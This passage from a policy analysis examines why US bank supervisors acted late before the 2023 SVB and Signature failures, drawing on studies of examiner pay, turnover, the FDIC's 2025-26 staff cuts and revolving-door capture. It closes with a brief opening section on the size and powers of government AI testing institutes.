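### How supervisors treated other banks

The teams supervising Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank could simply have been unlucky. *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?* (Gopalan and Granja, 2024) used confidential ratings from late 2020 to early 2023 to examine how supervisors treated US banks in general.

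Examiners understood interest-rate risk, but they began to downgrade exposed banks more often than others only after the Federal Reserve had started raising rates. Before rates rose, they lowered the market-risk rating of about 6 percent of the banks they examined, regardless of how exposed those banks were. From the second quarter of 2022, they lowered it for about 16 percent of the most exposed fifth and 8 percent of the least exposed fifth. By then, bond prices had already fallen, and one bank in 20 had unrealised losses of more than 3 percent of its assets.

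Supervisors reacted much less to uninsured deposits, the other half of the problem. Gopalan and Granja found no clear sign that banks with more of these deposits were more likely to get a worse rating, though some of their estimates are imprecise. Examiners also paid less attention to losses on bonds that a bank said it would hold until they matured. Accounting rules keep such losses off the balance sheet. These losses became a reason for downgrades only in the quarter when SVB failed.

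State and federal examiners behaved alike, although federal examiners had been stricter in the 1990s and early 2000s. Gopalan and Granja conclude that differences in resources probably don't explain the timing. That seems right for differences between agencies, but every agency may have had too few people. Examiners visited about 15 percent of banks each quarter, so visiting every bank once would take more than a year and a half. Interest rates rose from almost zero to over 5 percent in less time.

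The downgrades also had little effect. In a later presentation, *How (In)active was Bank Supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, Granja and Gopalan (2025) report that the share of long-term bonds in a downgraded bank's portfolio fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 21.5 percent. Some of these banks might have cut back anyway. Granja and Gopalan estimate that if supervisors had started two quarters earlier, unrealised losses would have been $9.4 billion lower by the end of 2022, or about 1 percent of the core capital of the additional banks supervisors would have downgraded.

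### Were examiners looking at the wrong things?

Critics of the agencies, particularly in the banking industry, think examiners had plenty of resources and wasted them on paperwork. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examination had become like management consulting, and that examiners should use their existing tools on core financial risks. Open Banker's *Good Intentions — Bad Results* calls the neglect of interest-rate risk in 2022 the biggest miss.

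SVB's 31 open findings partly support them. By my classification of the Federal Reserve's list, 13 concerned computer systems, cybersecurity or data, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk.

But the liquidity findings concerned weaknesses that mattered when both banks failed. In November 2021, examiners told SVB that its emergency funding plan was unrealistic and that it had not tested its sources of cash properly. In March 2023, SVB could not move its bonds quickly enough to borrow against them, and it had never made a test transaction with the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility. At Signature, a finding on the emergency funding plan had been open since the 2019 examination cycle, and that bank also failed to raise cash in time.

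Governance also mattered, because a competent risk department would have objected when SVB changed its risk model instead of its bond holdings. Examiners should have pressed harder on interest-rate risk, as critics say, but that would have required more specialist time or less work on other issues.

The critics' remedy, the higher thresholds that supervisors now apply to their findings, could also make slow supervision slower. Columbia University's school of public affairs summarised the case for these thresholds, which is that they focus examiners on material financial risks and limit overreach (Columbia SIPA, 2026). The counterargument is that supervision works best when it acts early. These aims can conflict, as SVB shows. In 2020, when interest rates were close to zero, an examiner would have struggled to prove that a breach of the bank's own limit was likely to cause serious losses.

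### From finding to action

Better staff can find a problem sooner, but finding it changes nothing unless someone has to act on it. At both banks, almost every step after a problem was found was optional or had no deadline.

The law that forces supervisors to restrict weak banks depends on capital, and the FDIC's inspector general noted that Signature counted as well capitalised (FDIC OIG, 2023). Other triggers depended on ratings. At the FDIC, an overall rating of 3 would have supported enforcement action, but examiners had to lower the rating first. They left Signature's management rating at 2 until the day before the bank failed, although the FDIC's reviewers thought a 3 would have been prudent from the second half of 2021. At SVB, a rating did trigger the enforcement process in August 2022, but there was no deadline for finishing the agreement.

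An agency can't escalate every problem it finds. The Federal Reserve issued 54 findings to SVB from 2019 on, and automatic penalties for each would have drawn attention away from the important ones. An agency could set deadlines only for a few serious failures, such as a bank breaking its own risk limits for months or failing its own stress test. By the deadline, supervisors would have to make the bank reduce the risk or explain in writing why they had not.

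Assigning new supervisors to a bank may also help. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that the FDIC rotate its case managers, the regional staff who review examiners' letters and assess each large bank's risk. SVB's new supervisors quickly found problems their predecessors had missed, but the old team's rating made them hesitate. Signature's examiners already changed too often, so rotation would help only if the FDIC had enough experienced people to rotate.

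Earlier action might not have saved either bank. In August 2022, SVB's own stress test showed that it was about $18 billion short of the cash it would need in a bad month. Supervisors could have ordered it to fill that gap at once, but depositors withdrew more than twice that amount on 9 March 2023 alone. To prevent the run, supervisors would probably have had to act on the breaches that examiners saw in 2020 and 2021 and make SVB reduce its interest-rate risk before the losses built up.

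## Pay, performance incentives and the departure of examiners

FDIC officials partly blamed higher-paying employers for the vacancies on the team supervising Signature Bank. If they were right, a government could improve supervision by raising salaries. But it would first need to know how large the pay gap is, whether the gap makes examiners leave, and whether banks become riskier when examiners leave.

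### Who earns more

Sources disagree on whether financial regulators earn more or less than people in the private financial sector. In 2014 Paul Kupiec of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that federal bank regulators were overpaid. He calculated that their average employee earned more than 2.7 times as much as the average bank employee, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Are banking industry regulators actually overpaid?* (2014). Schwarcz, in *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation*, concluded instead that private financial jobs pay about twice as much as similar government ones.

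Both can be right because they compare different people. The bank employees in Kupiec's comparison, many of whom worked at small banks, had an average salary of $49,540 in 2012. The regulators' average covers everyone from economists to secretaries, and secretaries at the OCC earned $79,182, according to Business Insider's *The Average Bank Regulator Is Makes More Money Than The Average Banker*. Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke, compared people in similar financial jobs and counted their bonuses.

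Schwarcz's comparison is more useful for predicting departures, because an examiner deciding whether to leave considers the job on offer, not what tellers earn. Kupiec also conceded that the regulators' pay advantage was smallest in the jobs that were hardest to fill, such as those for lawyers and economists with banking experience. The agencies had raised everyone's pay instead of targeting those jobs. An agency can pay generously on average and still lose the specialists who are hardest to replace.

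The best evidence on the pay gap comes from *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2025), which compares the same people's pay before and after they left US financial regulators. It matched government payroll records with online career profiles for 904 people. In 2023 dollars, they earned about $135,000 before leaving. In their first job afterwards, their base salary was about $206,000, and bonuses brought the total to $299,000, or 2.2 times their government pay.

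This probably overstates the pay gap for the average regulator, since people with good offers are more likely to leave. The salaries in the new jobs are also estimates based on job title, employer and location. The payroll records end in 2013, so the gap may have changed since.

### Nine agencies that changed how they paid

Most financial regulators used to get nearly automatic raises as they gained seniority. Between 1981 and 2006, nine federal agencies switched to performance pay, which made raises depend on a yearly evaluation. The OCC switched first, followed in the early 1990s by the supervisors of credit unions, thrifts, farm lenders and the big housing finance companies. The Internal Revenue Service switched in 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2002, the FDIC in 2003 and the regulator of derivatives markets in 2006.

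Chen and colleagues used these staggered dates to study how switching affected departures. For each switch, they followed the agency's staff from three years before to three years after, and compared them with people in the same occupation at agencies that had not yet switched. They then combined the results for all the switches. Their main sample covers about 32,000 people at ten agencies. The dates depended largely on when Congress let each agency set its own pay, so a coincidental wave of departures is unlikely to explain the results at every agency.

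In a typical year, 8.2 percent of staff left the government. Performance pay raised that rate by 3.4 to 4.5 percentage points, or 43 to 57 percent. Almost all of the additional leavers were under 60, so early retirement doesn't explain the increase. The effect peaked within two years and then declined.

Average pay did not change significantly, but pay became riskier. Promotions to senior rank became more common, and so did real pay cuts of about 3 percent or more, which include a salary that stayed flat while prices rose by 3 percent. The form of pay can therefore drive people out even when its average level stays the same.

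The evidence is weaker than the figure of nine agencies suggests. The housing finance regulator had performance pay from its founding, and the data on the Office of Thrift Supervision start only when it switched, so neither allows a before-and-after comparison. There were also few agencies left to compare with those that switched late. Under the study's rules, the FDIC's comparison group in 2003 seems to have consisted of the Treasury's financial crimes unit and the Office of Thrift Supervision, which already had performance pay.

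A second reform gives some support. In 2004 the government introduced performance pay for its top executives, and their departures rose by about 40 percent. But the comparison group came from bodies such as the Smithsonian Institution and the US Tax Court, whose managers may have had quite different career options.

### More output, and better offers elsewhere

Performance pay did seem to make regulators work harder. Since 2000, the government's official journal has named the staff who worked on each proposed or final rule. Chen and colleagues used these records and found that regulators were about two-thirds more likely to work on at least one new rule in a given year after their agency switched to performance pay.

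We can infer little about examiners from this, because the people who draft rules are mostly lawyers and more drafts don't necessarily mean better rules. An examiner's most useful work may be a long argument with a bank about the value of its loans, which is much harder to count than drafts. If an agency rewards what it can count, examiners may spend less time on such arguments.

People who left after the switch to performance pay got starting salaries 53 percent higher than comparable leavers from other agencies, or 69 percent higher with bonuses included. Chen and colleagues suggest that harder work gave them more valuable skills, and that performance-based raises and promotions showed employers which of them were good at their jobs. Performance pay may also have changed who left, so that more of the leavers could already have got a good offer.

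The increase in departures varied a lot between groups:

| Staff whose departures rose more | Increase in yearly departures (points) | Comparison group | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined during a recession | 5.2 | Joined at other times | 2.9 (not significant) |
| Gave up little pay to join | 4.1 | Gave up more pay | −8.1 (not significant) |
| Earned less than similar colleagues | 3.9 | Earned more | 1.5 |
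| Had few colleagues doing the same job in their office | 4.1 | Had many | 2.6 |
| Worked at agencies where staff found evaluations unclear | 3.8 | Agencies with clearer evaluations | −0.8 (not significant) |

Chen and colleagues take the first two rows to show that people more committed to public service stayed. The last two rows suggest that people left because they didn't trust the evaluations. When few employees do the same job, a manager has little to compare each one's work with, so the rating depends more on luck.

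It's harder to tell whether the agencies lost their best people. The leavers who earned less than similar colleagues may have been weak performers, in which case their departure did little harm. Or the old system may have undervalued them, and they left for employers who valued them more. The higher starting salaries favour the second explanation, but they come from a much smaller sample.

The researchers also modeled how federal executives decide whether to stay or leave, and used the model to compare pay policies. Making pay 1 percent more sensitive to performance raises departures by 0.8 percent and effort by about 0.1 percent. Raising the legal cap on salaries by 1 percent lowers departures by 1 percent and barely changes effort. This suggests that an agency worried mainly about keeping people should raise its top salaries before it adds bonuses. But the researchers estimated the model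 from executives' careers, and examiners may respond differently.

### Why the ablest might leave in a boom

Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, offer a theory of which regulators leave. They assume that people will accept lower pay to work for a regulator because they value public service or learn useful skills there. In the model, this willingness leaves the agency with the less able workers.

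In Bond and Glode's example, a highly skilled worker adds $600,000 a year to a bank's value and a less skilled one adds $300,000. Because banks compete for workers, each earns the full amount they add. Both would accept $150,000 less to be a regulator, so an agency has to pay $450,000 for the first and $150,000 for the second. The highly skilled worker is twice as productive but costs three times as much. For $450,000, the agency could instead hire three less skilled workers, who together would do 50 percent more work than the highly skilled one.

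The agency therefore hires highly skilled people only when it has money left after hiring all the less skilled ones. With a larger budget, it hires more regulators, but bankers remain more skilled on average.

To see what happens in a boom, suppose that only 12 less skilled workers exist and that the agencies have a combined budget of $4.5 million. The agencies can afford all 12 and a few highly skilled workers. Competition between agencies then raises the pay of the less skilled workers to half that of the highly skilled, because they are half as productive. In the boom, banks raise pay by half and the agencies' budget stays the same.

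| | Ordinary year | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Bank pay, highly skilled | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Bank pay, less skilled | $300,000 | $450,000 |
| Regulator's pay, highly skilled | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| Regulator's pay, less skilled | $225,000 | $375,000 |
| Staff the agencies can afford | 12 less skilled, 4 highly skilled | 12 less skilled |

The less skilled regulators stay because moving to a bank would gain them only $75,000, and they value their present job at $150,000. The agencies can no longer afford the four more skilled ones. Cutting the budget to $2.7 million in an ordinary year has the same effect. In the model, fewer and less skilled regulators then watch more bankers, and more misconduct goes unpunished.

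Actual departures are consistent with part of this account. Liberty Street Economics reports that more people leave regulatory jobs when banks are more profitable, but this doesn't show that those who leave are the most skilled.

Bond and Glode acknowledge that their results depend on less skilled workers being able to partly substitute for highly skilled ones. Three competent examiners are probably better than one brilliant one at checking ordinary loan files. But at Silicon Valley Bank, specialists quickly found liquidity weaknesses that generalists had missed, and more generalists might well have missed them too.

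This is also the main point of disagreement with Schwarcz, who thinks higher pay for regulators would be worth the money. He worries that regulators may have all the information about a complex product and still not understand it. He thinks the number of staff matters as much as their quality in enforcement, but that quality matters more in monitoring and writing rules. If he is right, an agency should pay far more for a few specialist posts, which it can do without raising everyone's salary.

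### Does higher pay lead to better supervision?

There is little direct evidence that paying examiners more improves supervision. Schwarcz points to Singapore, which pays its financial regulators at least as much as comparable private employers do. The International Monetary Fund credits this with helping the country become a successful financial centre. But Singapore differs from other countries in many ways, and Schwarcz acknowledges that it isn't a controlled experiment. The thrift examiners of the 1980s earned less than other federal examiners and had worse results, but they also had weaker powers and supervised a more troubled industry.

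A convincing study would need a natural experiment in examiners' pay. One candidate is a 1989 reform that brought FDIC salaries into line with those of other financial regulators. Researchers could test whether banks under the FDIC then became safer compared with similar banks under the Federal Reserve. But Congress changed much else about bank supervision that year in response to the savings and loan crisis.

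The indirect evidence is better. Chen and colleagues found that someone who earned 10 percent more than a colleague with the same occupation and length of service was about 1.2 percentage points less likely to leave in a given year. Part of this difference may exist because successful people earn more and also enjoy their work more, so a raise might have a smaller effect.

Departures leave an agency with less experienced staff, even if it fills every vacancy. New examiners at the FDIC train for three years. With training that long, an agency that loses 8 percent of its examiners each year and replaces them at once has about 22 percent of its examiners in training at any time. If 12 percent leave each year, the share in training rises to about 32 percent. At the higher rate, the agency has the same headcount but an eighth fewer fully trained examiners, and they have more trainees to teach.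 This assumes that trainees and veterans are equally likely to leave.

It is uncertain how much examiner turnover harms banks. Thrifts in one district took much more risk after the resignations of 1983, but that district lost nearly all its supervisory staff at once. No study measures what happens to banks when an agency's yearly turnover rises from 8 to 12 percent.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

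The FDIC hired more people after the bank failures of 2023, then cut back when the Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce. Its staff fell by about 20 percent in 2025, from over 6,300 to just over 5,000, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). The offices that supervise complex banks and wind up failed ones each lost at least a fifth of their people. Lawmakers quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape* said the agency also withdrew more than 200 job offers to examiners.

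Most of the people who left in 2025 chose to go:

| How they left | Employees |
|---|---|
| Deferred resignation programme | 593 |
| Early retirement or a payment to leave | 289 |
| Other departures, largely ordinary resignations and retirements | 481 |

Almost two-thirds of them accepted an offer to leave. Such offers avoid compulsory layoffs, but the agency doesn't choose whom it loses. People close to retirement or with good outside offers have the most reason to accept, and they include some of the most experienced and employable staff. As of February 2026, 17 percent of the remaining staff could retire that year.

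Some skills were already scarce. In 2024, 53 percent of the FDIC's most advanced examiners of computer systems were old enough to retire, according to PYMNTS's *Inspector General Report Points to Banks’ Cybersecurity Risks*. An agency can lose most of a small group like this without much change in its total headcount.

*Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* (Alix, 2026) describes downsizing and turnover across the federal banking agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the OCC. In a survey by the trade publication Bank Director, 35 percent of bank leaders thought the examiner on their latest examination was less experienced than those in previous years. The share was 42 percent at banks supervised mainly by the FDIC.

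These are impressions, and the survey can't show what caused them. An examiner may seem inexperienced because they are new to the job or only because they are new to that bank. Some will be FDIC hires from after the 2023 failures, who would still have been in training. Turnover was also a problem before the cuts. In February 2024, the inspector general listed the loss of examiners among the agency's main challenges, according to regreport.info's *Report finds workplace environment (in wake of sexual harassment charges), examiner attrition* (2024).

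### The case for fewer examiners

The FDIC says it looked for places to cut staff "without sacrificing the agency's ability to fulfill its statutory mission", as quoted in regreport.info's *DOGE cuts to FDIC workforce live on in ’26 operating budget* (2025). Its 2026 budget is $2.49 billion, $487 million less than the year before. The agency supervises fewer banks than it used to, and it plans fewer targeted reviews and fewer dedicated examiners at banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. It also now checks many smaller banks less often for compliance with consumer protection rules. Columbia SIPA lists other arguments for smaller teams, including a lighter burden on banks and pressure on supervisors to set priorities.

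Some of this is reasonable, since fewer banks need fewer examiners and consumer compliance reviews contribute little to preventing bank failures. But when banks disappear through mergers, the work shrinks more slowly than the number of banks. Eisenbach and colleagues' estimate of how the need for supervision grows with bank size implies that merging two banks of equal size reduces the supervisory hours they need by only about a quarter.

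The FDIC also expects to complete every full examination the law requires. This goal is undemanding because the law sets how often examiners must visit, with little about how well they must understand the bank. At Signature, the FDIC worked all its planned hours but still acted too late.

### What the cuts may do to banks

The inspector general wrote in March 2026 that the full effect of the restructuring "remains unknown". The published figures cover all FDIC employees, so they don't show how many examiner hours individual banks have lost.

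As a rough guess from Eisenbach and colleagues' results, if a bank's examiner hours fell by 20 percent, its chance of severe stress in the following year would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. Most FDIC banks are smaller than the ones in that study. The true effect could be larger, because the estimate leaves out any loss of experience, or smaller, if the FDIC mainly cut work that was of little use.

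Banks were generally healthy in late 2025, with strong earnings and fewer problem banks, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the cuts. Hirtle and colleagues found that additional supervision makes the most difference in downturns, so several good years could pass before harm from the cuts became visible.

Researchers may eventually be able to measure the effect, because some field offices probably lost a much larger share of their examiners to the offers to leave than others did. An office with many examiners near retirement age would have lost more people for reasons unrelated to the condition of its banks. Researchers could treat this as a natural experiment and compare those banks with similar ones supervised by offices with younger staff, but they would need the FDIC's personnel records.

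## Whether the prospect of an industry job makes supervisors lenient

Critics of the revolving door, the movement of staff between supervisors and the firms they supervise, worry that examiners who hope to work for a bank may be lenient with it. This concerns them more than the experience lost when examiners leave. PBS reports that Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated.

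Economists call this worry the capture hypothesis. The opposite view, the schooling hypothesis, is that regulators who want a well-paid industry job later have a reason to be thorough and demanding now, because firms pay for people who understand the rules and have a reputation for doing their jobs well. This is only partly reassuring, because those regulators also gain from complicated rules that few outsiders understand.

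If capture is common, lenient regulators should get the better industry jobs, and a law that makes those jobs less valuable should make regulators stricter. If schooling is common, both predictions should reverse, with strict regulators getting the better jobs and the law making regulators less strict.

### The careers of 34,000 bank regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used career histories from a professional networking site to track the job moves of people who had worked for a US bank regulator. They found 35,604 profiles, or about 34,000 people after removing duplicates, and covered moves from 1988 to 2013.

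More regulatory staff left for the private sector when the economy was doing well. In the 1990s, outside recessions, about 3.5 percent of the people in the sample did so each year, with a peak of 5 percent. Staff with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree stayed about two years less than others. The median stay was six years.

Stays became shorter over time. About 88 percent of people who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. These figures come from a straight trend line, not from a count of each year's recruits. The decline may look steeper than it was, since someone who spent a year at the FDIC in 1988 may no longer list it on their profile. 60 percent of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, where many employees never examine a bank.

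To test the two hypotheses, Lucca and colleagues counted the harshest public actions that each federal agency took in each state and year, such as cease-and-desist orders and withdrawals of deposit insurance. When enforcement was intense, slightly more regulators left for the private sector, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Moves into regulation rose about six times as much as departures did. The pattern also held when the researchers compared different states in the same year, so the national economy doesn't explain it.

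Lucca and colleagues think this fits the schooling hypothesis, in which people join a regulator when there is a lot to learn and leave when banks will pay for what they have learned. They also cite the comparison of state and federal ratings by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, which found that state regulators that gave harsher ratings lost more staff to the private sector.

The departures suggest that banks value expertise, but they are weak evidence that the prospect of a job makes anyone stricter. A bank under a cease-and-desist order needs people who know how to satisfy examiners, so it might hire from the agency even if nobody there had been trying to impress it. Agencies also recruit more when banks are in trouble, which could explain why more people joined them. The totals don't show whether the people who left were the strict ones. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly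 naïve" and warn against treating it as conclusive.

### Salaries that stop just below a threshold

A US law lets researchers see whether officials care about outside jobs while still in government. For one year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their former agency on behalf of a new employer, or represent or advise foreign entities. The law counts officials as senior if their basic pay is at least 86.5 percent of a certain top official's salary, a threshold of $172,400 in 2021.

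The restriction is fairly mild. A former SEC lawyer can join a firm that defends clients against the SEC and help colleagues prepare for a meeting with the SEC, but can't attend the meeting. The lawyer can also discuss SEC matters with Congress and other agencies.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used almost 22 million yearly pay records for federal civilian workers from 2004 to 2021 to look for people who kept their pay just under the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. To measure bunching, they fitted a smooth curve to the salaries further from the threshold and used it to estimate how many people would have earned each salary without the restriction. They also allowed for the ordinary clusters at the top of each pay grade.

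In a hypothetical agency, the curve might imply 20 people in every $1,000 band around the threshold:

| Basic pay | Staff expected | Staff found |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 below the threshold | 100 | 160 |
| Up to $6,000 above the threshold | 120 | 60 |
| $6,000 to $11,000 above the threshold | 100 | 100 |

There are 60 fewer people than expected just above the threshold and 60 more than expected just below it. So half of the 120 people who would have earned slightly more than the threshold seem to have held their pay down. Nobody seems to have given up more than about $6,000, because the number of people is back to normal beyond about $6,000 above the threshold.

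Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant bunching at 33 agencies, including the FDIC and the SEC. At these agencies, an average of 49 percent of people responded to the threshold and accepted a pay cut of $6,400.

The 49 percent is a share of the employees who would otherwise have earned just above the threshold, not of everyone at the agency. The $6,400 is the pay cut accepted by an employee for whom staying below the threshold was barely worthwhile, so the typical cut was probably about half that. Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe the $6,400 as 7.4 percent of the average salary, but it is less than 4 percent of the 2021 threshold.

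Their model gives a rough idea of what the restriction is worth to people:

pay given up in a year = chance of an industry offer that year × lifetime cost of the restriction

Someone with a one-in-ten chance of an offer who gives up $6,400 must therefore expect the restriction to cost about $64,000 if an offer comes. That amount seems plausible, since it is roughly a fifth of the first-year pay that Chen and colleagues estimated for people leaving financial regulators.

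The estimates have changed a lot between drafts. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarises an April 2023 talk, reports that 32 percent of staff responded and that the pay cut was $4,000. In July, Kalmenovitz and colleagues put the figures at 31 percent and $11,000. The figures of 49 percent and $6,400 date from October 2023, and Xiao lists the study as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*. The existence of bunching is much more certain than its size.

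The best evidence that the restriction causes the bunching comes from the SEC. Its lawyers, accountants and other middle managers were exempt until April 2014 because the agency had argued that the restriction made recruitment harder, according to *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule* by the watchdog group POGO. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant bunching at the SEC only after the exemption ended. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found a similar pattern in Congress, where staff began to keep their pay below a threshold after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by former staff paid above it.

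### Do these officials also go easy on firms?

Bunching shows that officials protect their chances of an outside job, but not that they do favours for industry. It occurs even at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the government's economic statistics and doesn't supervise any industry.

The evidence on leniency is mostly correlational. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that a typical agency with bunching imposes 8.9 fewer rules than other agencies, and that its rules require 2.1 million fewer hours of paperwork a month. But agencies with bunching differ from others in many ways. For example, they are more independent of the White House and oversee better-paid industries. Bank supervisors also do much of their work through examinations, so they may need fewer forms than an agency that relies on written rules. In their July draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledged that bunching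 isn't randomly assigned across agencies, and they took no position on whether the lighter burden was good or bad for the public.

The SEC again provides a better test. The restriction made industry jobs less valuable to SEC lawyers above the salary threshold, but not to those below it. When it took effect, enforcement by the lawyers above the threshold increased relative to enforcement by those below it. The capture hypothesis predicts this, because the lawyers above the threshold had less reason to please future employers.

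Even so, sorting could explain part of the change. If the lawyers most interested in industry jobs kept their pay below the threshold, those above it would tend to care more about enforcement. The difference in strictness between the two groups would then grow even if no individual lawyer became stricter.

### Officials who favoured future employers, and others who did not

Some of the clearest evidence for capture comes from patent examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that examiners grant more patents to firms that later hire them, according to a summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found a similar pattern among credit analysts, who work for private rating agencies. It compared their ratings with those that other agencies gave the same firms. Analysts who were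 about to change jobs inflated the ratings of their future employers, but there was no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other firms.

This makes it harder to argue that the analysts who left were simply generous to everyone, but it doesn't prove that they gave good ratings to get a job. An analyst who thinks highly of a firm may rate it well and also want to work there.

In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) found that SEC trial lawyers who left for law firms defending clients against the SEC had been more aggressive in enforcement, though there were some signs of favour-seeking among lawyers in Washington. By contrast, Miller and Curry (2026) found that federal prosecutors who later moved to private practice treated corporate defendants more leniently than prosecutors who stayed did.

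*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines what happened after financial firms hired former regulators. The number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24 percent between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator, its risk fell and its risk management activity increased. The change was largest when the new hire came from an agency that supervises firms' risks.

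This suggests that firms hired former regulators for their skill, although a firm that had already decided to be more careful might hire one for that reason. The evidence also can't rule out capture, because the new job could be a reward for leniency years earlier. Investors seem to like these appointments as well, since share prices rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to the industry on the day of an announcement, according to the journal's summary of *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*.

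People also move from industry into government. In *Reverse Revolving Doors in the Supervision of European Banks* (2023), Colonnello and colleagues found that about a third of the executive board members of Europe's national bank supervisors had worked in finance. Bank shares tended to rise when a supervisor appointed a board member with this background. Colonnello and colleagues think investors were responding to the appointee's closeness to the banks more than to their expertise.

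US evidence on senior officials is more favourable to the revolving door. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found that senior federal regulators who had moved between government and industry enforced more strictly than their peers and managed more complex regulations. Kalmenovitz worked on both this study and the one on bunching, so the difference in findings isn't a dispute between opposing groups of researchers. Agencies may give their hardest work to people with experience in both government and industry.

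### Why the findings differ

A patent examiner has a lot of personal control over whether an application succeeds and can use it to favour one firm. A bank's rating comes from a team whose managers review its work, so a bank examiner who wanted to please the bank would usually have to persuade colleagues too. Small favours are easier, because an examiner can accept a weak explanation or leave a question out of the next review, and nobody else may notice.

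A regulator can build a reputation for skill only if employers can see the work. A regulator's trial lawyers argue in open court against lawyers from the firms that might hire them. Bank ratings are confidential, so although the bank being examined can see how demanding an examiner is, its competitors mostly can't. Examiners therefore have less reason to impress the industry as a whole, but they still have reason to please the bank they examine.

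The effect also depends on why the employer hires former supervisors. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC doesn't suffer when the SEC is strict, and may get more business. Strict examinations hurt a bank, at least in the short run, but the bank also needs people who can find its problems before the next examiner does. Shive and Forster's results suggest that banks value this ability.

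The prosecutors in Miller and Curry's study don't quite fit this pattern, since they were lenient even though the law firms they go on to work for also see them in action. One possible reason is that many corporate criminal cases end in a negotiated settlement, where defence lawyers can see which prosecutors are accommodating but the public sees little of the bargaining. The leniency was clearest in cases involving big law firms, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

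Studies have found only weak evidence that job prospects cause widespread leniency among bank examiners, but their tests are not strong. None of them compares an examiner's ratings of a future employer with another examiner's ratings of the same bank. Researchers could make that comparison if they knew where examiners went to work, because state and federal examiners take turns at the same banks.

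### Cooling-off periods, recusal, rotation and pay

A cooling-off period makes former officials wait before they contact their old agency or take certain jobs. In the model of Kalmenovitz and colleagues, the effects on the federal government as a whole are small:

| Policy | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the restriction from one year to two | −0.5% | −0.13% |
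| Remove the restriction | +1.7% | +0.2% |

An agency would lose about one in every 1,000 suitable recruits under a two-year restriction. But only 2.2 percent of federal employees earn enough for the restriction to apply, so the loss could be much larger among highly paid specialists. The effect on leniency is small partly because people can avoid the restriction by keeping their pay below the threshold. The restriction would be harder to avoid if it depended on an official's duties instead of their salary.

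Banning former examiners from contacting their old agency seems better than banning them from taking industry jobs, because it makes their personal connections less valuable but lets them use their skills at once. Lucca and colleagues mention a stricter one-year rule for bank regulators that covers any compensation. Bair's lifetime ban would go further still. Examiners could no longer win a job at a particular bank by doing it favours, but they would also lose much of the reward for learning the work well. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out that officials may accept lower salaries because they expect well-paid jobs later. They favour a conditional restriction, which would let skilled regulators keep some of those opportunities.

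*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) also argues against a single rule and proposes restrictions that depend on the agency and the new job. This fits the evidence. A former examiner who manages a bank's risks is less of a concern than one who negotiates with former colleagues over the bank's rating.

Recusal means that an official stops working on a firm they might join. It suits the problem that Cornaggia and colleagues found, because the inflated ratings went only to the future employer. But it may come too late, because an official may hope for a job long before anyone discusses one. When a firm hires one of its examiners, an agency could therefore recheck its last few decisions about that firm. Recusal is also difficult where specialists are scarce, as they probably are at AI institutes whose staff can move to the developers they test.

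The Government Accountability Office recommended rotating the FDIC's case managers. Rotation limits how long one person can protect a firm, and the next person may notice what the last one missed. But examiners take months to get to know a large bank, so moving them every year would waste much of their time. Rotation would also do little about an examiner who wanted a job in banking and didn't mind where.

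Higher pay makes industry jobs less tempting and keeps experienced people longer, but none of these studies tests whether it also makes supervisors stricter. The form of pay matters too, since more regulators left after their agencies switched to performance pay.

Matching industry pay for every examiner would cost far too much, but closing the gap for ten specialists would cost about $1.6 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of the FDIC's 2026 budget. This assumes a gap of about $164,000 a year, which is how much more people earned after leaving financial regulators in Chen and colleagues' study.

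## What government AI institutes have and what they have changed

AI institutes are tiny compared with bank supervisors. Closing the pay gap for ten specialists would cost $1.6 million a year, which is a very small part of the FDIC's budget but more than a tenth of this year's funding for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The British and American institutes also have no legal power over the companies they test. Even so, companies have fixed some serious flaws because of the institutes' work.

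### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that the pace of progress surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

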